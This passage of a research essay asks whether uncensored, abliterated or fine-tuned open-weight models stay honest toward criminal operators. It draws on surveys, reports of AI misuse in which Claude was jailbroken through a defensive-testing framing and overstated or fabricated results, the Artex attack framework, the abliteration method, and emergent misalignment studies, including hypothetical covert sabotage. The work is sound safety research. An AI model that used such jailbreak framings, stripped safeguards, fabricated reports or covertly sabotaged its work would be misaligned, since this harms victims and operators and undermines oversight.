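Surveys of public repositories suggest that attackers often use models someone else has modified, whereas the argument from what an attacker wants assumes they do the modifying themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, from at least 1,055 makers. Makers published about 89 a month before Heretic came out in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. In early 2026, 54% of new ones were made with Heretic. Its developer's decision about what to minimise therefore shapes more than half of new unrestricted models, whatever their makers want.

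That developer is Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who doesn't talk like an attacker. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he calls AI models "tools" and objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask them. Someone who holds this view has good reason to want a model that obeys its user and doesn't deceive them.

Criminals then use these uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The hacking tools and malware generators were conventional programs built around models that somebody else had modified. Their makers added the malicious part through prompts, connected software and the user interface, and didn't change the model any further. NPR also reports that a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls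 got a recommendation for Heretic.

These users also don't seem to choose very carefully among models. One family, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's inclusion in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, which lets a developer install it with one command. If a criminal's model is faithful, this is probably because a hobbyist edited it conservatively, and only indirectly because the criminal wanted faithfulness.

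*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier survey by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), identified 11,598 uncensored models. That figure overstates how many models had their safeguards deliberately removed, since it includes some that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has over 19 million downloads. According to the survey, some makers train on collections of harmful material. Others delete the refusals and moral judgements from ordinary training data, so that the model learns to answer everything. As Lin and colleagues describe them, neither approach is intended to make the model deceive its user.

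Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Honesty toward the user matters less for these uses, because people can test code by running it and those who want role-play are asking the model to pretend.

### What sellers promise

Sellers mainly promise models without limits. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes adverts for WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that first appeared in July 2023. The original advert offered an alternative "without limits", privacy and easy money. WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025, costs $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and its sellers advertise unlimited use, faster responses and the full source code. The maker of a free rival, KawaiiGPT, says it is custom-built, not just a jailbroken version of somebody else's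 model.

Legal businesses advertise similarly. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin and reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests. Abliteration.ai is unusual in promising obedience itself, with a slogan about a model that does what the customer allows. None of these sellers promises in a slogan or headline figure that the model will be honest with the buyer.

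Sellers may leave honesty out of their adverts because buyers take it for granted. Refusals annoy people who use ordinary chatbots, so sellers naturally talk about those. But buyers might also not think about honesty at all, and we can't tell from the adverts which explanation is right.

Sellers can be less honest than their models. In February 2025, the creator of the chatbot Xanthorox began advertising it on darknet forums for $300 a month. The creator described it as custom-built, private and independent of the big AI companies. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The model readily disclosed its hidden instructions and repeatedly identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. Google confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models, in violation of its rules.

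Sancho and colleagues concluded from the model's disclosures that the fine-tuning had gone into removing guardrails and creating a flirtatious persona. A model's account of its own training isn't very reliable, but if this one is right, the seller never trained the model to keep the secret. The disclosures gave customers the truth but harmed the seller, so whether the model was faithful depends on which of them counts as the operator. Xanthorox also ran at least partly on Google's servers, so it is only indirect evidence about open-weight models.

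A compliant model can still give bad advice. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully call a plan for a bomb a great idea. A model that praises every plan is obedient in a sense, but it won't warn its user when a plan is going to fail. People who select models for enthusiasm could therefore make them less honest without intending to.

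### Has anyone removed a model's honesty toward themselves?

None of these studies, surveys or adverts describes someone deliberately modifying a model to be dishonest toward them. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive its user, but they do it to study deception and don't depend on the model for anything else.

This is what the argument predicts, but it is fairly weak evidence. 10a Labs searched mainly for words associated with removing refusals and for the work of known makers, while Lin and colleagues started from known uncensored models and datasets and traced their relatives. Both searches could easily miss a model whose maker removed its honesty and called the change something else, and any search of public repositories would miss a model modified in private.

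Published attacks may also be a poor guide to what criminals do when they modify models themselves. Murphy and colleagues mainly consider attackers who have to get past the filters of a company's hosted training service. Researchers also want results they can compare with other people's, so they tend to reuse the same tests of compliance and ability. A criminal could care much more about being lied to and never publish anything about it. This matters less for the many criminals who use ready-made models, since those models reflect the hobbyists' priorities whether or not the criminals share them.

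Even if makers don't aim to make a model less honest, an edit could do so by accident. The maker would probably publish the model without noticing, and other people would then copy it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original, and those copies stay available even if the maker discovers the fault and takes the original down.

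## How models have served the people misusing them

Adverts and training rewards show what people want from a model, and records of real attacks can show whether they got it. Most of these records focus on the victims and mention the model's conduct only in passing. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. In September 2025 Anthropic caught the group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

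### The espionage campaign of 2025

People chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before it broke into a system, used stolen logins to go further or took data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work between these decisions. Some outside researchers questioned how autonomous the attack was, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6647*.

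The group used Claude through Anthropic's service and had no access to the weights. It got past Claude's refusals by claiming the attack was defensive security testing and by giving Claude pieces of the work without the overall plan, and Claude then followed the group's instructions.

Claude's reports were less dependable. Anthropic found that it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", claiming to have logins that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to attacks that run without people.

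Anthropic doesn't quantify how much Claude's false reports hindered the attackers. In its example of a single break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so checking Claude's results may not have taken much human time, at least where they were easy to test. The false reports might partly explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded, but the targets also had defences.

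These attackers wanted accurate reports, didn't get them, and carried on anyway. This fits the earlier calculation that an attacker who can check a model's work can manage with a less faithful model. It also suggests that attackers tolerate false reports more readily than refusals, which they had to overcome before they could start.

The case is only indirect evidence about attackers who hold the weights. They can remove the model's refusals and show it the whole plan, and a model told it is working for spies might behave differently from one told it is testing a client's security. Nobody had edited or retrained this Claude, so the case can't show how tampering affects a model's honesty. It does show that a model can report falsely to its operator without any tampering, and a thief would probably get that fault along with the weights.

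A weight holder would, however, avoid the thing that ended the campaign. Anthropic noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts.

### Incompetence, false reporting and sabotage

When a model gives its operator a password that doesn't work, the cause may be incompetence, false reporting or sabotage, and the operator sees the same result in each case. The model may have misread the file that contained the password, which is incompetence. It may have made up a password after finding none, or said it had tested the password when it hadn't, which is false reporting. Or it may have found the right password and withheld it to protect the victim, which is sabotage. Incompetence and false reporting are also hard to distinguish because case reports seldom establish what the model believed.

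Investigators could learn more from the pattern of failures. An incompetent model should fail at the same tasks whoever is asking, and a model that habitually exaggerates its results should do so to honest users too. Sabotage should occur mostly in jobs that the model recognises as harmful. Investigators could test for sabotage by giving the model the same job many times, sometimes with an innocent purpose and sometimes with a criminal one, and comparing the results. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign contains no such comparison.

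Even so, the errors in that campaign look mostly like false reporting. Anthropic attributes them to hallucination, in which a model states invented things as fact. Frontier models also oversell their work on legitimate jobs, and Claude had little reason to sabotage work it believed was defensive.

But overstated results are much easier to discover than withheld ones. An attacker discovers that a password is false as soon as they try it. If Claude had deliberately ignored a way into a network and reported that there was none, the attackers would probably have moved on to another target without suspecting anything. Case reports are therefore more likely to include overstated results than withheld ones, even though a competent saboteur would withhold results.

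### Later operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators again used Claude through Anthropic's service, sometimes with access stolen from paying customers, so none of them had modified the weights. Six cases give some idea of how well the model served them.

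| Who gave the orders | Did Claude obey? | What is known of faults, checks and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Yes | Operator retested findings before relying on them |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Yes | Operator had agents vet findings from different AI models |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group | Yes | Operators told agents to require evidence |
| A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Mostly | Claude refused to name real people as militants |
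| A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Mostly | Claude refused some requests, including after it identified a document as defamatory |
| A China-aligned operator recruiting informants in Syria | Mostly | Claude declined to help with covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas |

The first three operators all built in some kind of check. One would expect this from operators who had learned not to trust a model's output, but careful hackers also test findings that come from people, so the checks don't prove that Claude had misled these operators. Across its hacking cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results, even when agents worked unattended for hours or days.

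The operator in Syria was in a much weaker position because they didn't know Arabic. Claude wrote the messages to possible informants, translated their replies, and then checked its own messages in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. A model trying to sabotage the work could have written flawed messages and then approved them. Anthropic doesn't report any such sabotage, though the operator would have had trouble noticing it.

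In the last three cases, Claude refused openly, so the operators could see that they hadn't got what they asked for. Two of them then tried something milder. The propagandist attributed the accusations to anonymous sources, and the company in the Malaysian case negotiated more innocent wording. The open refusals are modest evidence against the worry that models will pretend to help while secretly spoiling the work. The evidence is not stronger because a model that can refuse has less need to pretend, and an attacker who holds the weights would remove the refusals.

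Another of Anthropic's cases shows the difference between honesty toward the operator and honesty toward everyone else. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present the claims as confirmed. The operator learned from the caveats that the claims were doubtful, but wanted readers to take them as established fact. An operator who instead trained a model never to add caveats might no longer get such warnings.

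Sometimes it is the supplier who deceives the operator, as with Xanthorox. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The substitute model may have served those customers well, but a criminal who buys access this way can't be sure which model they are using or whether anyone has modified it.

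### Attackers using open models

Government agencies have more recently described attacks that use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September 2026. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which let a model carry out the steps of an attack, and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". In these attacks too, people still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to a summary of an FBI notice in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

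Artex, the framework attracting most attention, works with almost any language model. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common in the Artex installations that attackers controlled. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports the FBI's explanation that the models were capable and cheap, and showed a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Penetration testing is the authorised testing of a system's defences by trying to break in.

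If that is right, many of these attackers didn't need to modify the models. The FBI's explanation concerns the models' ordinary behaviour, and Greig's account doesn't mention altered weights or say whether the attackers ran the models themselves or paid a company to run them. At least some used other people's accounts, since Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen access keys to pay for the AI that was searching for more keys.

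This suggests a simpler reason for faithfulness to survive than that attackers want it. An attacker who meets no refusals has none to remove, so the model stays as obedient and honest as it was at release. That would explain faithfulness in unmodified models, but not in the jailbroken and custom models that, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets sell. It is much harder to find out how well those models serve their buyers.

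The models behind Artex evidently follow instructions well enough to do serious damage. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints part of the FBI alert, which links Artex to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access.

They needn't be very reliable to achieve this. The ten-step fraud discussed earlier failed if the model betrayed its operator even once. An agent trying to break into a network can fail repeatedly and try something else, and the result of each attempt shows whether it worked. The NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failure and cost little. Under those conditions, a model that is often wrong can still be worth running, so success in hacking is rather weak evidence of honesty.

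The NCSC also found the attacks noisy, which made them easy to detect. Poor skill or a framework built for speed is a likelier explanation than an agent sabotaging its operator by making noise on purpose, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks might put more weight on stealth. An agent can also harm its operator when outsiders trick it. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, reports that researchers at the Danish security firm Baldur tricked an Artex agent into attacking the machine it was running on.

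| Question | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Artex attacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the orders? | A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored | Various criminals and state-backed groups |
| Had anyone modified the model? | No | Unknown |
| Did it obey? | Yes, after the attackers disguised the purpose | Apparently, at least in the successful attacks |
| What did its errors look like? | Mostly false reporting | Noisy work, more like incompetence than sabotage |

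### What investigators don't see

None of these cases includes confirmed sabotage by the model, but such sabotage would be unusually hard to find. Investigators mostly learn of attacks that did damage or were caught. If a model quietly ruins a fraud, there may be no victim to complain, and the fraudster is unlikely to tell anyone.

Records of attacks could greatly understate how often models sabotage the people misusing them. Suppose 1,000 attackers each use a modified model, and 100 of the models secretly sabotage the work. If investigators record attacks involving one in five of the 900 other models, but only one in a hundred of those that sabotage, the record will contain 180 cases without sabotage and one with it. Sabotage would then make up about 0.6% of recorded cases, although 10% of the models were doing it. Investigators would also have to recognise the sabotage in that one case.

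AI companies are better placed to study misuse, because their logs include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic stopped several propaganda operations before they found an audience. But a company sees only its own customers and reports only on those it catches. A separate Anthropic study covered 832 accounts involved in malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which the company had banned. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring. The most detailed records therefore cover attackers who had no access to the weights, with few records of those who did.

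Investigators have little hope of learning from a victim's network whether a model was trying its best for the attacker. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), it is difficult even to prove that an attacker used AI. Sophos could do so in one case because the attackers had left their framework on a device the company was able to examine, which is unusual.

Continued use is some evidence that attackers are satisfied. Artex's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026, but ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June and late November, and 7,596 of those first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and defenders. Still, people don't usually adopt a tool that keeps failing them, so the models probably do roughly what most operators ask, at least as far as the operators can tell.

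## Experiments that delete refusals from the weights

Records of attacks seldom show whether anyone had modified the model, let alone how it behaved before. Researchers can abliterate a model themselves, give the original and the edited copy the same prompts, and see which answers change. This tests the last step of the argument from what an attacker wants, which is that the traits attackers don't try to remove will survive the edit.

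### Why deleting one signal might spare everything else

Each layer of a language model reads a shared list of numbers and adds to its values. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the list has 2,560 entries, so the model's state at any moment is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. Many concepts, including refusal, seem to correspond to directions in this space. Roughly, the further the state lies in the refusal direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

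Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how to find that direction and delete it. They gave a model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At every layer and at several positions in the prompt, they averaged the model's internal state over each set and took the difference between the averages as a candidate direction. They kept the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusals, provided that removing it barely changed how the model began its answers to harmless prompts.

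If *r* is this direction, drawn as an arrow of length one, and *x* is the model's state, the deletion replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*.

The product *r* · *x* measures how far the state lies along *r*, and the subtraction brings it to zero. Arditi and colleagues proved that changing the weights so that no layer can write along *r* has exactly the same effect. They tried the deletion on 13 models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and refusals fell sharply. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of computing.

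The edit removes one dimension out of thousands and leaves every direction at right angles to *r* unchanged. In a space this large, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. Their overlap is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Two random directions in Qwen3-4B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. So if honesty has its own direction, unrelated to refusal, the edit should barely change it.

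### Why the signals might overlap

Training doesn't pick directions at random, though, and the directions for related concepts may well overlap. Suppose a model has a direction for doubting a claim, which overlaps the refusal direction by *c*, and its state contains an amount *a* of doubt and *s* of refusal. Later layers that read the doubt direction get *a* + *sc* before the edit and *a*(1 − *c*²) after it. The table shows the readings for *a* = 1.

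| Overlap *c* | Prompt with no refusal signal (*s* = 0) | Prompt with a strong refusal signal (*s* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 before, 1.00 after | 1.10 before, 1.00 after |
| 0.3 | 1.00 before, 0.91 after | 2.50 before, 0.91 after |

With an overlap of 0.3, the deletion slightly reduces the model's doubt on ordinary prompts and removes most of it on sensitive ones, where the refusal signal had been adding to the doubt. A check that uses only harmless prompts would miss most of the change. Real models are more complicated, since later layers can compensate for a deletion or amplify it.

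There is some evidence that the refusal direction carries more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues looked at four models before they had been trained to follow instructions or refuse, and found that harmful prompts already moved the models' internal states along this direction. Refusal training seems to have used a signal that was already there. They say the direction's meaning is unclear, but that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". If so, an edited model could be less likely to warn its user that two chemicals give off a toxic gas when mixed. But research cited in *Fool's Gold* found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that the model would keep at least part of its ability to recognize danger.

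Refusal may also overlap with admitting ignorance. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons for a model not to answer: the request is harmful, the question is ambiguous, or the model lacks the information. They found a direction for each by comparing prompts that differ in one detail, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Pushing Qwen3-4B along one of these directions also changed how often it withheld answers for the other reasons. An attacker who weakens refusals might therefore get a model that says "I don't know" less often and makes up answers instead.

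Abliteration probably has a smaller effect than that experiment suggests. Itai and colleagues suppressed the signal by subtracting a fixed amount of it from every state, whereas abliteration removes only the amount present in each state. Arditi and colleagues compared the two operations and found that subtraction disturbed the model's handling of harmless text considerably more.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble replies in which the model says it lacks an ability or needs more information. But all 11 kinds draw on a shared core, along with smaller features specific to each. A very precise edit might remove only the safety refusals, but an edit to the shared core would weaken the other kinds too.

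*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives the clearest sign that honesty is separate from refusal. It strengthened and weakened features linked to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, which changed the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA but hardly changed its willingness to produce forbidden content. If honesty and refusal were closely tied, both should have changed. However, the experiment covered only one model and did not test whether deleting refusals affects honesty.

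### Abilities and obedience

Arditi and colleagues found that the edited models scored less than 1% lower on average on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest loss was in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score on school mathematics fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

Deleting refusals seems to damage mathematical ability most easily. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, changes on the same mathematics test ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the tool. Mathematics may be more easily damaged because a problem takes many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

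Young's study provides better evidence on obedience because it includes a test of instruction following. Across 42 edits, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Young also tried a stronger version of one edit on four models whose design had let part of the refusal signal through. On one of them, refusals fell by a further 20 points, but the model scored 10.4 points below the original on instruction following and 53 points below it on a programming test.

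An attacker who tries to remove every refusal may therefore lose some of the obedience they wanted. Most people would notice a drop of 53 points and go back to a gentler edit. But removing more refusals doesn't always cause such a loss. Young tested eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's own best edits of the same originals while keeping their average ability within a point.

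Arditi and colleagues also found that a model that had lost most of its own tendency to refuse still often obeyed instructions to refuse. They tested models with and without a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. With refusals deleted, the smallest Llama-2 model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one.

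Edited Qwen models mostly ignored the same instructions, so this isn't a general rule. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 models are more responsive to system prompts. Such a model would suit an attacker, since whoever runs the weights writes the system prompt and can delete the part about harm.

Compliance doesn't guarantee useful help, however. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma model for a tutorial on making a bomb, it recommended baking soda, citric acid, Epsom salt and food colouring, which is roughly a recipe for a bath bomb. A small model from early 2024 probably confused the two, but an answer written to mislead the user could look much the same. Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

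Edited models could also fail by repeating themselves or never finishing. Young found that at most 0.6% of any edited model's responses were empty, repetitive or unreadable. But Young switched off reasoning, the long working-out that many newer models write before they answer, and cut every response off after 512 tokens, so the test would have missed a model that reasons in circles for thousands of words. Itai and colleagues left reasoning on, and their model often collapsed into repetition when they interfered with its early layers. But they were adding and subtracting signals rather than abliterating the model, so their result is weak evidence of how often a carefully abliterated model gets stuck.

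Repetition loops can also have causes other than the edit. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports deleting a different signal from Llama-3.1-8B. The edited model fell into repetition in 13% of cases, but so did the original when run with the same software. With other software, the original did so in under 1% of cases. Someone who tests only the edited model could easily blame the edit by mistake.

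### Optimism, confidence and moral judgement

An edited model can follow instructions well and still make different decisions from the original. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task where there was nothing to refuse. A model played the research director of an investment fund and received analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate about a stock. It had to predict whether the stock would go up or down and give its confidence, the main risks and one sentence of self-criticism.

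Fafuła tested the original and edited versions of one Gemma and one Qwen model. Each version made 5,400 calls, covering 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks with five repeats. The originals made all 10,800 of their calls without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference between the versions was a side effect.

| Effect of the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that a stock would rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
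| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Share of calls looking only one week ahead | almost no change | about 95% to about 55% |

The market's rise over the period can't explain the edited versions' extra optimism, because both versions of each model read the same briefs. The edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. The optimism didn't improve their investment decisions, and every version did about as well as a coin flip.

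Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its calls with a confidence of 0.6 or less rose from 16% to 30%, while Qwen became clearly more confident. This difference suggests that deleting refusals doesn't simply make models bolder. Fafuła argues that the same deletion disturbs each model differently, depending on how its internal signals are arranged. That fits the idea of overlap, though Fafuła didn't measure any directions.

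Instruction following largely held up. All four versions formatted every answer correctly, and Qwen's scores on the other checks were identical before and after. Gemma did slightly worse when it had to name an event that would change its mind. The share of its answers that included a concrete price or level fell from 95% to 85%.

The optimism result deserves the most weight, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. Another registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed, and Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the runs. One maker edited both models with a procedure that isn't fully public, so a different edit might have different effects. The task also covered only one role and one language, Polish. Fafuła accepts that the optimism could be part of a more general agreeableness.

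Two software faults nearly spoiled the study. A pilot had suggested that the edit removed the model's doubts, but the two versions had been compressed differently, and a comparison without that difference overturned the finding. Later, Fafuła found that the edited Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it. Fafuła was right to exclude such faults from a study of abliteration, but they still affect people who download edited models.

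These are changes of temperament, and nothing in the study shows a model misleading its user on purpose. They could still cost an operator money. The fraudster from the earlier calculation, who stands to gain $100,000 or lose $900,000, might ask an edited model for the chance that a fraud will succeed. If the true chance is 85% and the model overstates it by 11 points, even sincerely, a fraud that loses $50,000 on average will seem to gain $60,000.

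Suppressing refusals can also affect moral judgement. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) suppressed the refusal signal in three small models as they ran, then tested them on other behaviours. The models often got worse at picking the morally correct answer in short everyday dilemmas, by up to 26%, though few attackers would mind this. The decline is what one would expect if the refusal signal overlaps with the models' representation of harm.

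Siu and colleagues also steered models to be less biased and to invent fewer facts. Social behaviours, which include uncritical agreement with the user, were the easiest to damage across all these interventions. The damage reached 76%, but that figure isn't specific to deleting refusals.

Deleting a model's refusals doesn't make it neutral, because some dispositions that a user might want gone survive the edit. Young cites a paper by Ko in which abliteration removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script the text was written in.

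### Accuracy and honesty

TruthfulQA was the only test on which every model that Arditi and colleagues edited did worse. The losses ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points across the 13 models, and from 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Bigger models lost less in all five families. The four Qwen models, from smallest to largest, lost 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points. If that pattern holds, the much larger open-weight models of 2026 might lose very little, but this is a long extrapolation from older models.

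One question was why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B denied that it does and said there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments "might not openly acknowledge the truth". However, when Arditi and colleagues asked a larger edited Llama-3 model for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it corrected them and explained why the Earth is round.

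Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions involve conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Rejecting a false premise may therefore rely partly on the same signal as refusing. A fraudster who wrongly believes that banks never check small transfers needs a model that corrects the mistake, but an edited model might be a little more likely to agree.

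A less trustworthy experiment found a larger effect. It appeared only as an online post, which the forum's filter rejected as machine-written. The experimenter had three models write free-form answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions before and after abliteration, and used two AI judges to decide whether each answer contained a falsehood. The share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% for a Qwen model and from 42.2% to 47.7% for a Llama model, but didn't change significantly for a Gemma model. The experimenter edited each model only once, and the judging agreed only moderately with human labels.

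Many of the new errors were invented details. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen answered that the composer was unrecorded, while the edited one confidently named somebody. This is roughly what one would expect if refusing and admitting ignorance share a signal. Claude similarly made up passwords during the espionage campaign, although nobody had edited that model.

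The same post reports that a probe reading the Qwen model's internal activity classified statements as true or false with about 87% accuracy, both before and after the edit. The model apparently still had the information but used it less. Whether this amounts to lying depends on how one decides what a model believes. The probe suggests that the model knew the correct answers, but Ren and colleagues treat a model's consistent answer to a neutral question as its belief, and these were mostly neutral questions. If the edited model kept giving the same wrong answer, they would count it as mistaken rather than dishonest, though an operator who couldn't check the answer would be misinformed either way.

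In another experiment, the edit made a model's reports more accurate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept such as "bread" in a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The original Gemma model detected only 10.8% of planted concepts and gave no false alarms. After abliteration, it detected 63.8% and gave false alarms in 7.3% of trials without a planted concept. The share of concepts it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. If half of trials contained a planted concept, the model's yes-or-no answers would be right about 55% of the time before the edit and 78% after.

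The researchers think that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, so the original model tended to answer "no" regardless of its internal state. Training models to affirm such states also made them detect more planted concepts, which supports this explanation. Abliteration improved detection in four other models too. However, the edited Gemma model was more fragile and became incoherent when the researchers planted concepts more strongly.

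Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a model reports truthfully on itself, and deleting refusals helped. It is still very different from asking a model whether it finished a job. The result also shows that side effects are hard to predict from the overlap between directions alone. Deleting refusals raised detection almost sixfold, even though the main signal separating the concepts the model noticed from those it missed was almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09).

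## Experiments that train models to comply with harmful requests

Deleting the refusal signal is a fairly narrow change, but it often leaves some refusals behind. Makers who want fuller compliance can instead fine-tune the model on harmful requests followed by helpful answers, but this gives them less control over what it learns. A model trained on a few thousand examples of an assistant helping criminals could learn to answer every request. It could also learn to behave like the kind of character who helps criminals, and such a character might cheat its own customers.

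### Training on insecure code

The worry dates mainly from February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad malicious or deceptive behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

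The model didn't behave like this most of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight free-form questions, which the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%. The newer GPT-4.1 seems more susceptible, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for it.

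According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for educational purposes. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, concluded that both the code and the intention behind it matter.

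Betley and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and found that these "jailbroken" models behaved differently from the insecure-code models. So learning to comply is at least partly separate from learning to be malicious.

Training on wrong advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same fields did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery.

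| What the assistant does in the training examples | Does the user get what they wanted? | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes secure code | Yes | No misalignment |
| Writes insecure code for a user who asked for it | Yes | No misalignment |
| Writes insecure code for a user who didn't | No | Broad misalignment |
| Gives wrong advice | No | Broad misalignment |

In both cases that produced misalignment, the assistant lets down the person it is working for. In compliance data, the assistant usually gives the user what they asked for, such as a convincing fake bank letter for a fraudster. If models learn mainly from how the assistant treats its user, training on compliance should be much safer for the attacker than training on bad code or bad advice. But the assistant in compliance data is also willing to hurt strangers, and a model might generalise from that instead.

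The separation also works in the other direction, since a model can become more deceptive without losing its refusals. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets chosen because they cause emergent misalignment. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse. If *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and *r*′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

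(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

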